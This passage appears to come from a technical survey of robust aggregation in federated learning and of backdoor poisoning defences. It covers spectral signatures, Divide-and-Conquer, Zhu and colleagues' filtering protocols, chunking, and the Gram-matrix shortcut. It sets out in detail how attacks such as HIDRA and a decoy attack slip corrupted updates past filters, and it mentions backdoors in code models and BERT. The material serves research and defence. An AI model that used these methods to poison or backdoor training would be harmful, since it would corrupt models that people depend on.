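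They therefore scored each image by its learned representation, the list of numbers it produces in one of the network's later layers. They first trained a network on the poisoned data. For each label, they found the top eigenvector of the representations and removed the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones. They then trained a network from scratch on the rest.

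The same procedure failed on the raw images, which vary too much for a single pixel to stand out. A trained network amplifies the altered pixel because that pixel strongly predicts the label. In one case, poisoned car images in the cat class moved the mean representation by only about 8% of its length, but the top singular value, which measures the spread along the top eigenvector, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The length of the representation alone was not enough to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones.

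The tests used CIFAR10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In the main results, the first network misclassified between 74% and 99.9% of the test images that contained the trigger. After removal and retraining, the rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data, even in one case where 57 poisoned images escaped removal.

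One pass has weaker mathematical support than full filtering. Tran and colleagues proved that it separates the clean and poisoned groups if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, or a distance of about 7.7 when ε = 0.1 and σ = 1. The variance of both groups must be at most σ², so the poisoned vectors have to form a compact cluster, whereas the full filter's proof assumes nothing about the corrupted vectors. An attacker can violate these conditions by spreading the poisoned representations out or moving them closer to the clean ones. The limit on how far nearby vectors can shift the mean offers little protection, because a backdoor depends on whether the network trains on enough poisoned examples.

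In most cases, the method found no poisoned images from a later hidden-trigger attack, described in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019). Researchers have still continued to use it for detection. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) applied it to models of program code and tried singular vectors besides the top one, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tuned it for the same purpose.

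### Divide-and-Conquer: filtering client updates

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr applied a similar filter to federated training in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021). Their method, Divide-and-Conquer (DnC), scores the clients' updates in every round. They judged it impossible to compute the top eigenvector for updates with around a million coordinates, so DnC computes it on 10,000 coordinates chosen at random. It then removes the highest-scoring clients, as many as the server assumes to be malicious, and averages the full updates of the rest. The server can repeat the filtering with new random coordinates and keep only the clients that are never removed, but the experiments ran it once per round.

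DnC did much better than earlier rules when all clients held similar data. In one experiment on CIFAR10, 20% of the clients were malicious and could see the honest updates. The strongest attack on DnC reduced accuracy from 67.6% to 61.5%. With MultiKrum, the best of the earlier rules in this experiment, accuracy fell to 30.8%.

The defense failed when the clients' data differed. On a dataset of handwritten characters, an attacker who could see the honest updates reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that honest updates do not point in a common direction in this setting, so malicious ones are hard to identify. Attackers who could not see the honest updates reduced accuracy by at most 12.7 percentage points.

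DnC's theoretical support is the lemma from spectral signatures, so it also assumes that the malicious updates form a compact cluster. Sampling coordinates weakens the protection further. Suppose a model has a million parameters, the honest updates vary independently in each coordinate with variance 1, and the malicious updates are shifted from them by the same amount in every coordinate. A sample of 10,000 coordinates contains only a hundredth of the squared distance, so a shift of 20 standard deviations looks like a shift of 2, while the honest variance along any direction is still 1. An attacker can therefore place the malicious updates ten times as far away as they could if the server used all the coordinates. For a model with d parameters, this factor is √(d/10,000), so it grows with model size.

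Lee and colleagues state that DnC's dimension reduction does not yield a strong aggregator. Their method, RandEigen, compresses each vector by a random projection, which mixes all the vector's coordinates.

They also object, citing an analysis by Choudhary and colleagues, that DnC removes outliers along only one direction because it never recomputes the eigenvector. An attacker can exploit this with a decoy, even if the server uses every coordinate. Suppose ten of 100 clients are malicious and the honest updates have variance 1 in every direction. One malicious client sends an update a million units from the honest mean, and the other nine send updates 1,000 units away in a perpendicular direction. The decoy determines the top eigenvector, along which the other nine look ordinary. DnC removes the decoy and nine honest clients whose scores are slightly higher than the rest. The nine malicious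 updates remain, and they move the average by 9 × 1,000/90 = 100 units. A more distant decoy would let the attacker send the other nine updates from farther away and move the average more.

The full filter would remove the nine in its next filtering round. The attack that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed against DnC gave every malicious client the same update, so their experiments did not test this weakness. Later strong aggregators also filter client updates in every training round, but they recompute the eigenvector after each removal.

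## How was filtering first built for neural network training?

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees*, proved error bounds for federated learning that runs a full filter in every round and tested the method on image classifiers. The AISTATS conference published the paper in 2023 under a shorter title. Choudhary and colleagues credit it with the first practical strategy for running strong aggregators. However, four of its seven authors had already filtered neural network updates in 2020. Chunking, the shortcut that later removed the method's guarantee, also comes from that earlier work.

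### The 2020 forerunner

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Bidirectional Protection in Federated Learning*, wanted to protect a federated system against both malicious clients, which may send false updates, and a curious server, which may study honest updates to learn about the clients' private data. The usual defence against the server is secure aggregation. Each pair of clients shares a random vector, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The random vectors cancel in the sum, so the server can recover only the total, but a filter needs separate vectors to compare.

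They solved this by splitting the clients into random groups. Secure aggregation runs inside each group, and the server filters the group averages. Larger groups hide each client better, but a single malicious client can corrupt a whole group. The proof requires fewer than a twelfth of the groups to be corrupted, even if every malicious client lands in a different group. With the 25 groups used in the tests, the proof covers at most two malicious clients, but the tests included ten.

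Wang and colleagues also introduced chunking, which cuts each update into k sections and filters each section separately. They estimated that one round of filtering takes about nd² operations without chunking. Chunking reduces this to nd²/k but raises the error from order σ√ε to order σ√(εk). They suggested k = √d and said this would take nd operations, but their formula gives n·d^1.5. Reaching nd would require d sections of one coordinate each, which would make the filter a weak aggregator like the coordinate-wise median.

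In the first test, 20 clients, five of them malicious, trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 97.5% without an attack and at least 96.1% under two attacks meant to reduce it. The filter did worse when each client held only three of the ten digits. In that setting, one backdoor attack succeeded every time, but Wang and colleagues reduced its success rate to 40% by averaging within groups.

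### The protocol

Here n is still the number of clients, and s is the number of examples each client holds; Zhu and colleagues write m and n for these. In each round, as is usual in federated learning, every honest client takes H steps of gradient descent on its own s examples and then sends its update to the server. In some versions, the server shuffles the updates into buckets and averages each bucket. It then runs a robust aggregator on the resulting vectors and adds the output to the parameters w. If this takes w outside a fixed region, the server moves it back to the nearest point inside.

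In the simplest case, H is 1 and there are no buckets. Each honest update is then a gradient averaged over s examples and multiplied by the learning rate η. Averaging divides the variance by s, so if single-example gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, the updates have variance at most η²σ²/s.

The paper offers five aggregators for the last step. Two are the filtering and no-regret loops. A third uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one model generates artificial vectors and another is trained to distinguish them from the received updates. The generator is trained to imitate the updates while keeping its variance below σ² in every direction, which prevents it from reproducing a distant cluster of outliers. The aggregator returns the mean of the generated vectors without computing any eigenvectors.

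The remaining two methods add buckets to filtering and no-regret. The server groups the vectors into buckets and averages each bucket before applying the method. Honest vectors can include a few very long ones, which make their mean less reliable. The bucket averages are less extreme, so the server can estimate the mean more precisely. The idea comes from an older statistical method called median-of-means. Other researchers use buckets instead to cope with clients whose data differ.

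### The proved rate

The theorem limits the distance between the trained parameters and w*, the parameters with the lowest expected loss on the distribution that the examples come from. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the best possible worst-case error is of order

σ · √(ε/s + d/(ns)).

In the paper's symbols, the square root is √(ε/n + d/(mn)). The term ε/s is the attacker's contribution. The term d/(ns) is ordinary sampling error, which remains even if all clients are honest, because ns examples only approximate the distribution. The strong bound on bias has no such term because it measures the error from the mean of the honest vectors.

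No protocol can avoid the first term, because an attacker can hide rare values by reporting zeros, as in the two-point example. Here the non-zero values are so rare that only a fraction ε of clients hold any. These values can contribute about (σ/3)·√(ε/s) to the true mean without pushing the variance above σ². With 600 examples per client and ε = 0.2, the server's estimate of the mean is off by about 0.0064σ.

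For the upper limit, Zhu and colleagues reuse the convergence argument of *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* with a better aggregator. Suppose the aggregated gradient is always within Δ of the true one. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gradient can change and λ the minimum curvature of the loss. With a learning rate of 1/L, an exact gradient step multiplies the distance to w* by at most 1 − λ/(L+λ), and the aggregation error adds at most Δ/L. After T rounds,

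‖w_T − w*‖ ≤ (1 − λ/(L+λ))ᵀ · ‖w₀ − w*‖ + (2/λ) · Δ.

If L = 10 and λ = 1, the first term falls below 1% of the starting distance within 50 rounds. The second term is a permanent error of up to 2Δ.

The size of Δ depends on the aggregator. The table leaves out σ, constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Aggregator | Δ | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean | √(εd/s + d²/(ns)) | 1/2 |
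| Filtering, first threshold | √(ε/s + d²/(ns)) | 1/2 |
| No-regret, first threshold | √(ε/s + d²/(ns)) | 1/6 |
| GAN | √(ε/s + √(d/n)/s) | well below 1/2 |
| Filtering or no-regret, second threshold | √(ε/s + d·log d/(ns)) | well below 1/2 |
| Filtering with buckets | √(ε/s + d/(ns)) | well below 1/2 |

In the paper's comparison, only filtering with buckets matches the lower limit exactly, but it tolerates fewer malicious clients. Zhu and colleagues therefore call their rates "nearly optimal" in the abstract of the conference version. They leave open whether any efficient aggregator can achieve the optimal rate with a breakdown point of one half. The GAN's formula cannot hold when parameters far outnumber clients, because it would fall below the lower limit.

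The factor d² arises because clients reuse the same examples in every round. The parameters then depend on those examples, so the error bound must hold at every parameter setting at once. The proof covers the parameter space with a fine grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with d. The chance of failure at each point, δ, must therefore be exponentially small in d, which makes log(1/δ) proportional to d. With the first threshold, the squared error contains d·log(1/δ), which becomes d². With the second, log(1/δ) is added to d·log d instead of multiplied by d, so the squared error grows only slightly faster than d.

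The clients' fixed datasets also explain an apparent conflict with a later momentum-based method, whose error shrinks towards zero as training continues. Zhu and colleagues point out that the analysis of that method treats each round's gradients as independent, as if honest clients received new examples every round.

For neural networks, the sampling term is much larger than the attack term. The attack term is larger only if the number of parameters, d, is below εn, which is 20 when 20 of 100 clients are malicious. With a million parameters and 600 examples per client, the formulas in the table give worst-case error limits of about 4,100 for both the median and filtering with the first threshold, and about 4.1 for filtering with buckets. Real errors can be far smaller, but the theorem does not show that plain filtering beats the median on a network of this size, even though plain filtering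 has a much better bound on its bias in a single round.

The theorem's guarantee is also weaker for neural networks, because their losses are not convex. It guarantees only that at some round the squared length of the true gradient is at most (2L/T)·(F(w₀) − F(w*)) + Δ², where F is the expected loss. As with Sever, the model can still be poor when the gradient is small.

### The experiments

Zhu and colleagues tested the aggregators on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing. Most tests used a network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. They distributed the training images at random among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. In each round, every honest client trained on its own data for five passes, in batches of ten.

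Computing the top eigenvalue for the whole network required too much computation, so the first implementation split each layer into intervals of 1,000 parameters and ran the aggregator on each interval separately. For a million parameters, this reduces the work of computing all the eigenvectors from about 10¹⁸ operations to about 10¹². Because each interval has its own filter, the server can discard a client's values in one interval and keep that client's values in the next.

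The aggregators also need a bound on the honest variance. Zhu and colleagues set it by hand to 10⁻⁵ in most tests, with a learning rate of 10⁻³. The first version of the paper used five attacks:

- The Krum attack and the trimmed-mean attack search for the updates that do the most harm under the rule they are named after. Both try to reduce accuracy.
- The model poisoning attack plants a backdoor, using updates optimised to look ordinary.
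- In the model replacement attack, a malicious client trains a backdoored model and sends the difference between it and the current model.
- The distributed backdoor attack divides one backdoor among several malicious clients. It started from an already trained model, so the variance bound was 10⁻⁴ and the learning rate 0.1.

The comparison covered Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and three versions of Bulyan, a procedure that uses another rule as a component. Bulyan's designers reported that its error does not grow with d. Zhu and colleagues object that this result assumes a fixed limit on the distance between two honest updates, whereas Krum's analysis allows that distance to grow with √d. A later version of the paper includes six attacks and nine rules for comparison.

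Filtering and no-regret did well under every attack, and each of the older rules failed under at least one. Krum and the Krum version of Bulyan lost accuracy under the Krum attack. The trimmed mean failed under the trimmed-mean and model poisoning attacks. The median and the other two versions of Bulyan failed under model poisoning.

None of the five attacks was designed to defeat a filter, so these results show that filtering resists attacks designed for other purposes. In 2020, Wang and colleagues had argued that the search behind the Krum and trimmed-mean attacks becomes intractable against a filter, and they left designing a dedicated attack to future work.

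The versions with buckets did worse than plain filtering and no-regret, although the theory gives them the better rate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the bucketed versions did worse because of their low breakdown point, and simple arithmetic supports this. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server pairs clients at random, as with the buckets of two used in the tests, about 18 of the 50 buckets will contain at least one malicious client, which raises the corrupted fraction from 20% to 36%. Averaging in pairs halves the honest variance, but the attack part of the error bound for filtering, which is proportional to σ√ε/(1−2ε), still doubles from about 0.75σ to 1.5σ.

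The GAN needed many vectors to learn from, so its tests used 1,000 clients, 200 of them malicious. Each interval had 100 parameters, the variance bound was 10⁻³ and the learning rate was 0.1. The GAN was usually faster than filtering and no-regret, but it was less accurate and was sensitive to its settings, which makes it hard to deploy. Bulyan was left out of this comparison because, combined with Krum, it would have taken about 200 hours per round.

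Another test on MNIST varied the share of malicious clients. Filtering and no-regret both worked well up to 40%, and no-regret broke down at 50%. No-regret did better than its theory guarantees, since the paper's stricter figure for its breakdown point is one sixth, which is below even the 20% used in the main tests. The attacks were evidently far from the worst case that the theorem covers.

Zhu and colleagues also ran Sever on the clients' updates after the model had converged at epoch 20. It did not stop the model poisoning attack, probably because malicious vectors no longer stand out once a model has learned the backdoor. Sever missed backdoored images for the same reason.

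### Where the experiments depart from the theorem

The tested system differs from the one in the theorem in several ways:

- **Loss.** Even the theorem's weaker result for non-convex losses requires a gradient that changes smoothly. The test network used ReLU units, whose output has a sharp bend at zero, so its gradient can jump.
- **Local training.** The main theorem assumes one gradient step per round. MNIST has 60,000 training images, or 600 per client, so five passes in batches of ten amount to 300 steps. An appendix extends the theorem to several local steps, but it assumes a variance bound for the whole update instead of deriving one. It checks this assumption only for simple problems such as estimating a mean. It also requires a learning rate that falls over time, while the paper states a single rate for each test.
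- **Buckets.** The theorem sets the number of buckets to εn + log(1/δ). With 20 malicious clients out of 100 and a 5% chance of failure, this gives 23 buckets, most of which would contain a malicious client. The tests used 50 buckets.
- **Threshold.** The theorem's threshold grows with the number of coordinates, while the tests used a constant.

For filtering with the first threshold, the formula is

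ξ = [2(1−ε)/(1−2ε)²] · [1 + d·log(d/δ)/(εn)] · η²σ²/s.

The last factor is the variance bound for one update. With 100 clients, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 2,200 times this bound for an interval of 1,000 coordinates and 3.7 million times for a million coordinates.

The formula is conservative, but the top eigenvalue has to grow with the number of coordinates when coordinates outnumber clients. A set of 100 vectors can vary in at most 99 directions. If each of 1,000 independent coordinates has variance 1, those 99 directions share a total variance of about 1,000, so the top eigenvalue must be at least 10. For a million coordinates, it must be at least 10,000. A constant that suits short intervals would be much too low for the whole vector, and the filter would keep discarding honest clients. The hand-set value also has to suit every layer and every stage of training, even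 though the spread of honest updates can differ between them.

Chunking is the most serious departure, because it changes how the error grows with the size of the model. By the 2020 formula, cutting a million parameters into intervals of 1,000 can make the error about 32 times as large. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that splitting the parameters into K groups raises the sample complexity, the amount of data needed, by a factor of √K. If the error is what grows by √K, each client would instead need K times as many examples to compensate, because the attack term falls only with the square root of the number of examples per client. Choudhary and colleagues later designed an attack that exploits the intervals.

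A faster filter could make chunking unnecessary. Algorithms whose running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data already existed in 2019. Zhu and colleagues mention them as possible replacements but consider them hard to implement, because they rely on solving large optimisation problems or an elaborate scoring method called quantum entropy scoring. Their paper ends with the question of whether a simple and practical protocol can reach the optimal rate in linear time.

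## What does cutting the vectors into chunks cost?

Cutting each vector into chunks and filtering every chunk separately lets an attacker repeat a small error that the filter permits in all of them. Choudhary and colleagues presented such an attack, HIDRA ("high dimensional attack on robust aggregators"), at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Against chunked filtering, it produces a bias of order √(εd), which grows with the number of parameters, d, as fast as the error of the coordinate-wise median. In experiments, it reduced image classifiers to random guessing.

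HIDRA exploits two weaknesses. First, each filter stops at a fixed threshold, so an attacker who knows the threshold can place corrupted vectors just below it. This alone causes only a small error. Second, cutting the vectors into chunks lets these small errors add up.

### The room below the threshold

The threshold ξ has to be higher than the honest variance σ², and the attacker uses up the difference. The attacker puts all the corrupted vectors at a single point, just far enough from the honest mean to raise the variance along that line to ξ. Choudhary and colleagues calculate this distance as

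z = √[(ξ − σ²) / (ε² + ε(1−ε)²)],

and the mean then moves by εz.

In the running example, ε is 0.1, the honest variance is 1 and the threshold is 9. The formula gives a maximum distance of 9.4 and a maximum shift of 0.94. These are slightly below the limits of 9.5 and 0.95 that the covariance identity gave, because the formula still includes the variance of the honest vectors that the attacker has replaced.

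The corrupted vectors do not raise the variance above the threshold in any other direction. The variance they add is largest along their own line and falls with the square of the cosine of the angle to it. The honest vectors contribute at most σ² in any direction. The filter therefore stops immediately without removing any vectors.

The attacker can choose the line. HIDRA is designed to stop the model from learning, so it shifts the corrupted vectors from the honest mean in the direction opposite to the mean itself. This pulls the average towards zero and can even reverse it. If the honest mean has length 0.5, shifting the average by 0.95 leaves it with length 0.45, pointing the opposite way.

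For a single chunk, this result confirms the theory. In the example, the filter's guarantee caps the error at 1, and the attack reaches 0.94. Earlier attacks had caused far less bias than the proofs allow, so the strong bound might have been loose. HIDRA shows that it is tight, meaning that an attacker can cause a bias of the same order.

The two-point example showed that no rule can guarantee an error below the order of σ√ε, but that example depends on rare, extreme values. HIDRA does not need an unusual distribution, because it relies only on the gap between the threshold and the variance of the honest vectors.

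### From one chunk to the whole vector

The server joins the results for the chunks end to end to form the full update. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared errors of the chunks add up to the squared error of the whole. If each of c chunks has an error of length b, the total is

√(b² + b² + … + b²) = b√c.

Since the chunk length is fixed, the number of chunks is proportional to the number of parameters, d, and the total error grows with √d. A network with 320,000 parameters has 320 chunks of 1,000. With an error of 0.95 per chunk, the total error is 0.95 × √320, or about 17. For 1.7 million parameters it is about 39, and for a billion it is 950. If the error per chunk is the same, chunks of 1,000 coordinates give a total error about 32 times smaller than chunks of one coordinate, but this advantage does not increase with model size.

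Longer chunks reduce the error only slowly. Lee and colleagues measured about 35 seconds per training step for chunks of 1,000 coordinates and 263 seconds for chunks of 5,000. This fivefold increase in length made each step take about 7.5 times as long, but by the formula it reduces the error only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

When each chunk is filtered separately, the filter can't use the fact that the same vectors are unusual in every chunk. In the example, the ten corrupted vectors lie 9.5 from the honest mean in each chunk, close enough that the filter keeps them. Over all 320 chunks combined, they lie about 170 from the honest mean in a single direction and raise the variance in that direction to about 2,600. If the honest vectors still have variance 1 in every direction, a whole-vector filter with a threshold of 9 would remove all ten in its first round.

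A better rule inside each chunk would not restore the strong bound. Suppose that, in one coordinate of every chunk, a tenth of the vectors have the value 3.16 and the rest are zero. There are two possible explanations:

- All the vectors are honest, and a different tenth of them has the rare value in each chunk. The honest mean is then 0.32 in every chunk.
- The honest vectors are all zero, and the same corrupted vectors supply the value in every chunk. The honest mean is then zero.

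Any rule that handles one chunk at a time receives the same data in both cases, so it gives the same answer. In one of the two cases, its error is at least 0.16 per chunk, or 2.8 over 320 chunks. With enough vectors, the honest data in both cases have variance at most 1 in every direction, which meets the usual condition. A whole-vector rule can tell the two cases apart because the corrupted vectors are outliers in every chunk at once.

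How much more accuracy chunking loses than whole-vector filtering depends on how the honest vectors vary. Choudhary and colleagues derive the √d growth by assuming that the threshold for one chunk is at least as high as the top eigenvalue of the whole honest vectors. This holds if the variation in different chunks is unrelated and there are many vectors. At the other extreme, an honest client that deviates in one chunk deviates correspondingly in all the others. The variances then add up, and the top eigenvalue for 320 chunks could reach 320. A whole-vector filter would then need a threshold 320 times as high, which would allow an error of 17, the same as chunking.

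Updates from 100 clients probably fall somewhere between these extremes, because the variance of hundreds of chunks is spread over at most 99 directions. Chunking can therefore increase the error by at most a factor of √c compared with a whole-vector filter whose threshold is the same multiple of the honest variance. The absolute error of 17 does not depend on this comparison.

Zhu and colleagues' implementation also used the same threshold for every chunk, which gives the attacker extra room in chunks where honest updates vary little. A server could set a separate threshold for each chunk, but Choudhary and colleagues point out that the attacker could then adjust the distance in each chunk. Every threshold must still be above the honest variance of its chunk, so the attacker always has some room. Separate thresholds would make the total error proportional to the square root of the sum of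 the chunks' honest variances. This could be a real improvement if a few chunks account for most of the variance, but the error would still grow with √c if the chunks are similar.

### The experiments

Choudhary and colleagues kept the main setup of Zhu and colleagues, with 20 malicious clients out of 100, chunks of 1,000 coordinates and a variance bound of 10⁻⁵. The threshold was √20 times that bound. The networks had the same kinds of layers, with about 320,000 parameters for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1.7 million for CIFAR10. They trained the networks for 100 rounds on the first two datasets and 400 on CIFAR10.

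The attacker knew the aggregator and its threshold, and in the main tests could also read every honest update before sending its own. The tests covered filtering and the no-regret algorithm, but not the sum-of-squares method, because current solvers cannot handle more than about ten coordinates in a reasonable time.

The first question was whether the bias matched the theory. The predicted value is

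√(εc) · √[ξ / (ε + (1−ε)²)],

which is about 0.058 for 320 chunks and 0.13 for 1,700. These numbers are small only because the updates are small. The variance bound corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.0032 in any direction, so a bias of 0.058 is about 18 standard deviations. The formula leaves out the honest variance, which would lower the prediction by about 12%.

In the tenth round of training, HIDRA's measured bias agreed almost exactly with the prediction and grew with √d against both aggregators. Other rounds gave largely the same result. Two older attacks, Krum and inner-product manipulation, caused much less bias. Their bias also accumulated across chunks, but the gap between them and HIDRA widened as the number of coordinates increased.

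With filtering, a model trained on MNIST reached 94% accuracy without an attack and 7% under HIDRA. Random guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

| Aggregator and attacker | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, attacker sees all updates | 87 | 70 | 62 |
| Filtering, attacker sees only its own clients' updates | 86 | 65 | 26 |
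| No-regret, attacker sees all updates | 87 | 70 | not run |

The no-regret algorithm would have taken several days to train one model on CIFAR10. In the same setup, the older attacks reduced accuracy by less than five points.

The difference arose because the filter discarded the corrupted vectors from the older attacks but none of HIDRA's. Choudhary and colleagues also tried the trimmed-mean attack for 20 rounds. The filter caught all of its vectors every time, but it removed them one by one and recomputed the eigenvectors after each removal. This older attack failed to bias the model, but it slowed training so much that the researchers did not complete the runs.

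An attacker usually cannot read the updates of honest clients. In the tests with limited knowledge, the attacker saw only the honest updates that its own 20 clients would have sent, and used their average to estimate the direction of the honest mean. Choudhary and colleagues call the resulting loss of effectiveness relatively small, which is true for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but not for CIFAR10, where the damage fell by more than half, from 62 points to 26. Those 26 points were still more than the older attacks achieved with full knowledge.

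They also varied the share of malicious clients from 1% to 20%, again letting the attacker see all updates. Accuracy fell by 74 points on Fashion-MNIST with 5% malicious clients, and by more than 20 points on CIFAR10 with 10%. On MNIST and CIFAR10, accuracy fell most steeply between 10% and 20%.

The attack remains strong with few malicious clients because the bias depends on the square root of their share. By the formula, cutting the share from 20% to 5% roughly halves the bias, and at 1% about a fifth of the bias remains. When there are fewer malicious clients, each can send a more distant vector. If the threshold is √20 times the honest variance, the safe distance is about 4.5 standard deviations at 20% and 19 at 1%. But even 1% is a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated for large federated systems, and the attack assumes that this share is present in every round.

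Lee and colleagues later repeated the attack on chunked filtering with 20% malicious clients. Accuracy fell to 9.8% on MNIST and 10.1% on Fashion-MNIST. Plain averaging gave 10.0% and 8.8%, so the filter offered essentially no protection. This matches the theory, because a filter that removes nothing returns the plain average.

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 130 million parameters, using 20 clients to classify the sentiment of short texts as positive or negative. With chunked filtering, its accuracy was 92.9% without an attack and 43.7% under HIDRA, slightly worse than random guessing. HIDRA's effect is therefore not limited to small image networks, although this test used few clients and only 20 training steps.

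### How far the result reaches

HIDRA is consistent with the theorem about filtering, because the strong bound applies to a filter that scores whole vectors, and the implementation scores each chunk separately. Within each chunk, the filter kept the error to the order given by the theorem. Against a whole-vector filter, HIDRA could cause only one error of that order, measured against the honest variance of the whole vector, instead of one in each chunk.

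Later papers sometimes describe the result more broadly. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) cites HIDRA in calling strong aggregators "impractical and vulnerable to attacks in high-dimensional settings". The two criticisms apply to different implementations. The paper bases the first on the memory needed for a d-by-d matrix, which whole-vector filtering requires. HIDRA's √d growth applies to chunked filtering, which avoids the large matrix. Showing that strong aggregation cannot work in practice would also require showing that no practical amount of computation and memory is enough to filter whole vectors. Choudhary and colleagues do argue that the computational burden is fundamental to the problem.

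The experiments do not separate the effect of chunking from that of the known threshold. RandEigen, Lee and colleagues' whole-vector method, withstood HIDRA, but it both avoids chunking and replaces the fixed threshold with a test of whether the top eigenvalue has stopped changing. The arithmetic suggests that, for large models, chunking matters far more than the known threshold. In the example, a known threshold alone permits an error of 0.95, and adding chunking raises this to 17. Keeping the threshold secret would also be an unreliable defence, because an attacker could estimate it from the variance of its own clients' updates.

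Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that HIDRA "is not meant to be a stealthy attack" and that a specialised defence could recognise it. They leave stealthier versions to future work. The published version would be fairly easy to detect, because all the malicious clients send the same vector and a server could look for duplicates. An attacker could probably defeat a simple version of this check by adding small random differences, which would bring the attack only slightly closer to the threshold.

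The original study tested only image classification and attacks that reduce overall accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues believe the method could be adapted to backdoors and targeted attacks, since the corrupted vectors can lie in any direction, but they did not try this. The conference's reviewers noted that the paper offered no countermeasure and that all the networks had the same type of architecture, so it is uncertain how severe the attack would be on others. When the reviewers also asked about Divide-and-Conquer (DnC), Choudhary and colleagues tested the decoy attack against it on 1,000 coordinates of CIFAR10 gradients. The bias rose as they moved the decoy farther away, and DnC accepted all the malicious vectors except the decoy.

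## Is filtering the whole vector really too expensive?

HIDRA's damage grows with model size only because the server filters the vectors in short chunks. At the sizes tested by Zhu and colleagues and by Choudhary and colleagues, a server can filter whole vectors with about a hundredth of the arithmetic it takes to filter the chunks. Zhu and colleagues cut the vectors because finding the top eigenvalue of the whole model's covariance matrix took too much computation, and Choudhary and colleagues argue that strong aggregation inherently requires this much computation. Their high estimates come from computing all the eigenvectors of a d-by-d matrix, but a filter uses only the top one, and 100 vectors vary in at most 99 directions.

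### The argument that the cost is unavoidable

Choudhary and colleagues estimate that finding the top eigenvector for 10,000 coordinates takes about 150 seconds on one processor core. If the time grows with the cube of the number of coordinates, 320,000 coordinates would take about 57 days. The covariance matrix would also need about 410 gigabytes of memory, and their servers had 96.

These figures describe one way of doing the calculation. The argument that the bottleneck affects every strong aggregator rests on a reduction, a proof that any fast strong aggregator can be turned into a fast way of finding the direction of greatest variance. If finding that direction is slow for some inputs, strong aggregation must be slow for them too.

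The reduction covers sets of vectors built as follows:

- The honest vectors come from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, so each has a length close to √d.
- Half of the corrupted vectors lie along a random direction b₁, and the other half along a perpendicular direction b₂.
- The corrupted vectors also have lengths close to √d, so their length does not give them away.

Together the two corrupted groups pull the mean towards b₁ + b₂. The variance is greatest along b₁ − b₂, because the groups lie on opposite sides of the honest vectors in that direction. The reduction finds b₁ − b₂ in four steps:

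1. Subtract the aggregator's output from the plain mean. The difference points roughly along b₁ + b₂.
2. Select the εn vectors whose directions match this difference best. With high probability, these are the corrupted ones.
3. Take one of them and find another that is perpendicular to it.
4. Scale both to length 1 and subtract one from the other.

This takes on the order of nd operations, not counting those needed to run the aggregator. By comparison, the fastest method Choudhary and colleagues know of for finding the direction on this class of inputs takes d³ operations for an exact answer or about n²d for an approximate one, whichever is smaller.

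The reduction does not prove that either task is slow, and these inputs are easy. Two corrupted vectors in the same group have an inner product of about d, while for any other pair it is typically no larger than about √d. When d = 320,000, √d is only several hundred. A program can pick a vector at random and compute its inner product with all the others, which takes nd multiplications. If the vector is corrupted, the rest of its group can be identified by their large inner products with it. When ε = 0.1, it takes about ten tries to find one group and about twenty more to find the other. This requires far fewer than n²d multiplications when n is large, so the reduction does not rule out a fast strong aggregator.

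In their conclusion, Choudhary and colleagues claim more narrowly that the vulnerability is fundamental to strong aggregators that are deterministic and meant to work for all feasible distributions. They suggest randomised defences as future work. But when there are few vectors, even a deterministic filter can avoid the d³ computation.

### Filtering with the Gram matrix

Let X be the n-by-d matrix whose rows are the vectors after subtracting their mean. The covariance matrix is XᵀX/n, which has d rows and d columns. The Gram matrix is G = XXᵀ/n, which has only n rows and n columns and contains the inner product of every pair of vectors. If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, multiplying both sides of Gu = λu by Xᵀ gives

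(XᵀX/n)(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu).

So Xᵀu is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the same eigenvalue. This is exact, and it covers every direction in which the vectors vary.

The filter does not even need to compute Xᵀu. If u has length 1, the squared distance of vector i from the mean along the top eigenvector is

τᵢ = nλuᵢ².

In the running example, ten of 100 vectors are corrupted and lie at distance 20 from the honest mean, and the top eigenvalue is 36.9. Each corrupted vector has uᵢ² of about 0.088, so its score is 100 × 36.9 × 0.088, or about 324, the same as before.

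The server also needs to compute the inner products only once. Removing a vector deletes its row and column but leaves the other inner products unchanged. The mean does change, but the server can correct for that within the small table. If Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the original vectors i and j, the new entry for each pair, before dividing by the number of remaining vectors, is

Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ − rⱼ + r,

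where rᵢ is the average of row i over the remaining vectors and r is the average of all the remaining entries. Each further round then takes about n³ operations, or a million for 100 vectors. Even 40 rounds, the most a filter would need at ε = 0.2, add only about 1% to the cost of the original table.

The table below compares the multiplications needed for 100 vectors. The counts are rough estimates based on the published settings, not measured running times, and they leave out constants.

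| Calculation | 320,000 coordinates (MNIST) | 1.7 million coordinates (CIFAR10) |
|---|---|---|
| All eigenvectors of the full covariance matrix, d³ | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| All eigenvectors for chunks of 1,000, 1,000² · d | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹² |
| Gram matrix, n²d | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |

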